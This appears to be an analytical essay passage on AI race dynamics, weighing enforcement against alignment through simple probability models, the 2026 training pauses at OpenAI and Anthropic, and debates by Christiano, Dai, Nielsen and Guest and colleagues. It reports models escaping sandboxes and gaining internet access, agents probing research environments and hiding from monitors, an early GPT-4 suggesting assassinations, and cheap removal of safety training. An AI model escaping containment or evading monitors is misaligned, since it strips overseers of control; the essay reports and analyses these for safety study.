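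The model leaves out several things that could change these results. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, one contributor pointed out that developers need some safety for their AI to work in the real world at all, and suggested adding a government regulator. If a regulator could make every team keep its safety level s at 0.8 or higher, the risk would never exceed 20%, however hostile the teams were. Teams in the model also cannot choose to wait. In Carlsmith's later example of two countries that may each prefer to hold back if the other does, learning that a rival is being cautious makes the race safer.

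The original model also assumes that the winner will use its AI however dangerous it is. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, consider a developer that can decide not to, and describe a "dangerous valley" where an AI is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but still too dangerous for society. Suppose a developer would earn $10 billion from a release and lose $100 billion in a catastrophe that cost everyone else $10 trillion. It will release the AI once the risk of catastrophe falls below 10%. If alignment researchers reduce that risk from 20% to 5%, the developer goes ahead, and everyone else faces an expected loss of $500 billion that they would have avoided if the risk had stayed at 20%. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that let a regulator block such a release.

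### The pauses of 2026

Two leading AI companies voluntarily slowed down in 2026, which gives some idea of what developers do with extra time. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused advanced training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. In September, another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models.

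The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws it had found and resumed training on 1 October.

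So developers can find serious problems even during a short pause. But most of the problems the company described were security flaws, and fixing them makes an AI easier to contain without changing what it tries to do. The speed of the repairs also doesn't show that they were sufficient. OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had also patched the weaknesses they had found earlier in the year in its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that neither group had verified this.

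In late September OpenAI also shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This is good evidence that employees can still stop a product their company has invested heavily in. Shelving the release also kept the model away from customers who might have misused it. But OpenAI still had the model, so its leaders or a thief could still have misused it.

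Anthropic went further in November, when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that he wanted to hold the company to a higher standard (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

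Anthropic used the delay partly to transfer dozens of engineers from making models more capable to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It also fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and began training sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes their parameters harder for attackers, including small groups, to steal.

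The transfers may matter more than the delay. If 150 people moved, they would do about 17 person-years of work in six weeks, but 150 if they stayed for a year. The transfers are also easy to reverse, since an engineer who can move from capabilities to safety in November can move back in February, or to a military project if a government demands it.

A six-week pause in pretraining is long for a company in a close race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would give up almost half of it. Anthropic limited the loss by continuing smaller experiments during the pause, which also means that progress did not stop.

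Competition has also limited how cautious Anthropic is willing to be. It now waits 14 days before using a new model to develop later ones, so that AI does not immediately start speeding up its own improvement. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors, and says the company may lengthen the wait. The race model would predict this for a careful team with close rivals.

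None of these companies supports a long halt. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants laws that require testing and block the training or release of models too capable for their safeguards. According to UA.News, he thinks only legislation can make everyone comply.

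The pauses are therefore evidence that a few companies will accept delays of days or weeks and can use the time productively. They are much weaker evidence about enforcement between states, because a company that pauses voluntarily doesn't threaten anyone. A government that orders a foreign company to stop may gain the same six weeks but provoke retaliation. Nobody has measured how much the pauses improved alignment, so we can't use them to judge how much risk of conflict extra time is worth.

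### How much risk of conflict extra time is worth

A simple calculation shows what matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that alignment succeeds with probability 0.5 if nobody intervenes, 0.7 if enforcement buys more time, and 0.2 if the attempt at enforcement causes a conflict. If c is the chance that it does, enforcement makes success more likely when

(1 − c) × 0.7 + c × 0.2 > 0.5.

This is true when c is below 40%. Few people expect a moderate agreement on AI safety to have close to a 40% chance of causing a conflict, so on these numbers it would be worth attempting. An unannounced attack on a rival's data centres might well have a higher chance than that.

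The answer depends heavily on how much the extra time helps. If it raises the chance of success only from 0.5 to 0.55, enforcement is worthwhile only when the chance of conflict is below about 14%. If a six-week delay adds one percentage point, the limit is about 3%. It makes little sense to risk a war for a short pause, though a company can still take one voluntarily. A conflict that did less damage to alignment would raise the limit. If alignment still had a 0.4 chance of success in a conflict, enforcement would help as long as the chance of conflict was below about 67%.

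Doing nothing could also lead to conflict. *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a race between governments could make war between great powers more likely. If doing nothing carries a 20% chance of conflict and the other figures stay the same, its chance of success falls from 50% to 44%. Enforcement is then better if its own chance of causing a conflict is below 52%.

Enforcement may also fail without causing conflict. A government might sign an agreement and then cheat, so that nobody gains any time. If this happened in half of the peaceful cases, the average chance of success across all peaceful cases would be 0.6, and the original limit on the acceptable risk of conflict would fall from 40% to 25%. Verification is therefore valuable even to people who worry mainly about war, because an agreement that reliably provides extra time justifies more risk than one that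 may not.

The calculation includes only the effect on alignment. Enforcement might also stop a small group from causing a catastrophe, which is a reason to accept more risk. But a war would kill people whether or not alignment succeeded, which is a reason to accept less.

### Whether coordination or alignment has to come first

If enforcement and alignment compete for time and political attention, it matters which is needed first. Christiano discussed this after his 2016 essay on destructive technology. *Recent AI control posts* quotes the argument he was trying to answer. According to that argument, if humanity gets its "house in order" before dangerous AI arrives, nobody will build that AI and alignment will have been unnecessary, but if humanity never does, some later technology will destroy civilisation even if alignment succeeds.

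Alignment therefore makes a difference only if humanity learns to coordinate after dangerous AI arrives but before the next destructive technology does. Christiano gave a crude model of this in an exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk. Let P1 be the chance of coordinating before AI that would be catastrophic without alignment, and P2 the chance of coordinating before the next destructive technology. If there were no later dangers, solving alignment would be worth 1 − P1, the chance that it turned out to be needed, but with later dangers it is worth only P2 − P1.

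Suppose that P1 is 0.2 and that, if humanity fails to coordinate before AI, it has an even chance of coordinating in time for the next danger. Then P2 is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The value of solving alignment falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which is still very large. Christiano argued that later dangers reduce the value of alignment by at most about half, and that in practice the reduction would be much smaller.

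Dai thought a 50% chance of coordinating later was much too hopeful. He pointed out that Christiano's essay argued only that AI could help people coordinate as much as it helped them create destructive technology, and this doesn't imply that they will coordinate in time. If the chance of coordinating later is 10%, P2 is 0.28 and solving alignment is worth only 0.08, a tenth of its value in a world without later dangers.

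Neither Christiano nor Dai had much evidence for a particular figure. Aligned AI could help governments monitor agreements and find compromises, which supports Christiano's view. But it could also help a small group create the next destructive technology sooner, leaving less time to coordinate. If AI lets small groups do what only states could do before, Dai's pessimism seems more justified, because an agreement between a few governments would no longer be enough.

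The model treats alignment as if someone could simply solve it. If alignment instead succeeds with probability A, and q is the chance of coordinating later after failing to coordinate first, humanity gets through both dangers with probability

P1 + A × q × (1 − P1).

With P1 at 0.2 and both A and q at 0.5, this is 40%. Raising A by 0.1 adds 4 percentage points, while raising P1 by the same amount adds 7.5. Early coordination is worth more in this example because it removes the need for alignment to succeed in time, though it may be much harder to achieve. If an attempt at early coordination raises P1 by 0.1 but causes a conflict that reduces A to 0.2, the total falls to 37%, slightly worse than making no attempt.

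In the discussion of *Recent AI control posts*, Christiano also imagines how coordination before AI might work, with a single agency controlling all technology invented after 1950, including computers and chip factories. The agency would not need to watch everyone, because building a rival chip industry in secret would take hundreds of people, and police already watch criminal groups of that size.

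This plan depends on the same limit on people that AI may remove, so the agency would have to take control before capable AI was widespread. Readers objected that the plan would amount to a global dictatorship and asked how anyone could remove the agency from power. Christiano replied that he was calling the plan possible, not desirable. He also doubted that such an agency could remain stable without progress on controlling AI. If he is right, alignment work can't wait until coordination is complete.

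Others put alignment first. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, developers first build AI that is very powerful, roughly human-level, and still safe. The paper calls it plausible that alignment will be easy at that level. This AI could then help with the harder work that follows, including enforcement. But if a developer waits until it has such AI before coordinating with others, its competitors may have reached the same point and the models may already be spreading.

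Better protection of models' parameters doesn't have to wait for either. It reduces the number of groups that can misuse AI and makes a pause more useful, because rivals cannot steal the paused model and keep developing it.

### Whether alignment work can backfire

In his 2025 talk on artificial superintelligence, Nielsen disputes the assumption made so far that progress on alignment is good. He thinks much alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities by making AI easier to sell, which brings in money for further development. Companies will pay for safety that customers want, but safety work such as preventing a future biological weapon falls behind because nobody makes much money from it.

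He adds that safeguards are unstable because an unrestricted system is much easier to build than an aligned one. Seeking the truth about the world is a fairly clear goal for an AI, whereas people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal. Armed forces and some open-source developers will want fewer limits than a company that sells to the public, and they can reuse methods that others developed for safer models.

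OpenAI's GPT-4 shows how the same method can make a model both more useful and more dangerous. OpenAI first trained it on human feedback to be as helpful as possible, then trained it further to refuse harmful requests. Guest and colleagues recount that when a tester posing as an anti-AI radical asked the earlier version how to slow AI progress, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named some of them. OpenAI never intended to release that version, but someone who stopped after the first stage would have had a very obedient model that refused few harmful requests.

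Some readers of Nielsen's talk objected that developers could align an AI to a principle such as not inventing technologies that institutions cannot keep up with, and that this AI would slow dangerous research instead of speeding it up. Others thought he gave too little weight to loss of control, since AI systems that ran enough robots and infrastructure could kill everyone without any new weapon. One reader said that companies were already racing and would build superintelligence whether or not it was aligned, so researchers who quit alignment work would mainly make it less safe.

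The last objection is a strong argument against abandoning alignment work altogether, but a weaker defence of every project called alignment, because some may speed up the race more than they make it safer. Suppose a project reduces the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 5% but brings dangerous capabilities forward by a year. If each extra year of exposure carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the project is clearly worthwhile. The added risk would cancel the benefit only if the project brought those capabilities forward by about five years.

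Guest and colleagues accept part of Nielsen's worry, which they call the relative progress problem, and propose choosing projects more carefully. Companies already have good reasons to pay for alignment work that makes their products more useful, so governments and charities should pay for work that reduces large risks without adding much to capabilities. They could also share some findings only with groups that work on safety. This would limit the harm but make those findings harder for outsiders to check, which is also one of the ways conflict damages alignment research.

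A more direct problem for the argument about small groups is that the principal, meaning whoever the AI is aligned with, may want to cause harm. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem. Better alignment makes the AI more useful to such a person and less likely to turn against him, which removes a risk that might have deterred a cautious plotter.

Most commercial models are aligned to their developer's intentions, so better alignment reduces misuse by customers. But it makes misuse easier if the developer's own leaders are the plotters, or if a group steals a model and retrains it. Guest and colleagues cite 2023 research in which removing most of a language model's safety features cost only hundreds of dollars for someone who had its parameters.

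They rank four problems roughly by the harm they expect, with the bad principal problem last, and remain confident that alignment efforts can be very beneficial overall. Someone who worries mainly about small, well-resourced groups would probably rank it higher. Their proposed remedies are mostly forms of enforcement, such as limits on access to computing power and model parameters.

These measures would make it safer to solve alignment, and most of them carry much less risk of war than trying to shut down another country's AI projects. But they do little to restrain a developer's own leaders. The main checks on those leaders are outside inspectors and employees who can refuse orders, and a government in a conflict would be tempted to weaken both.
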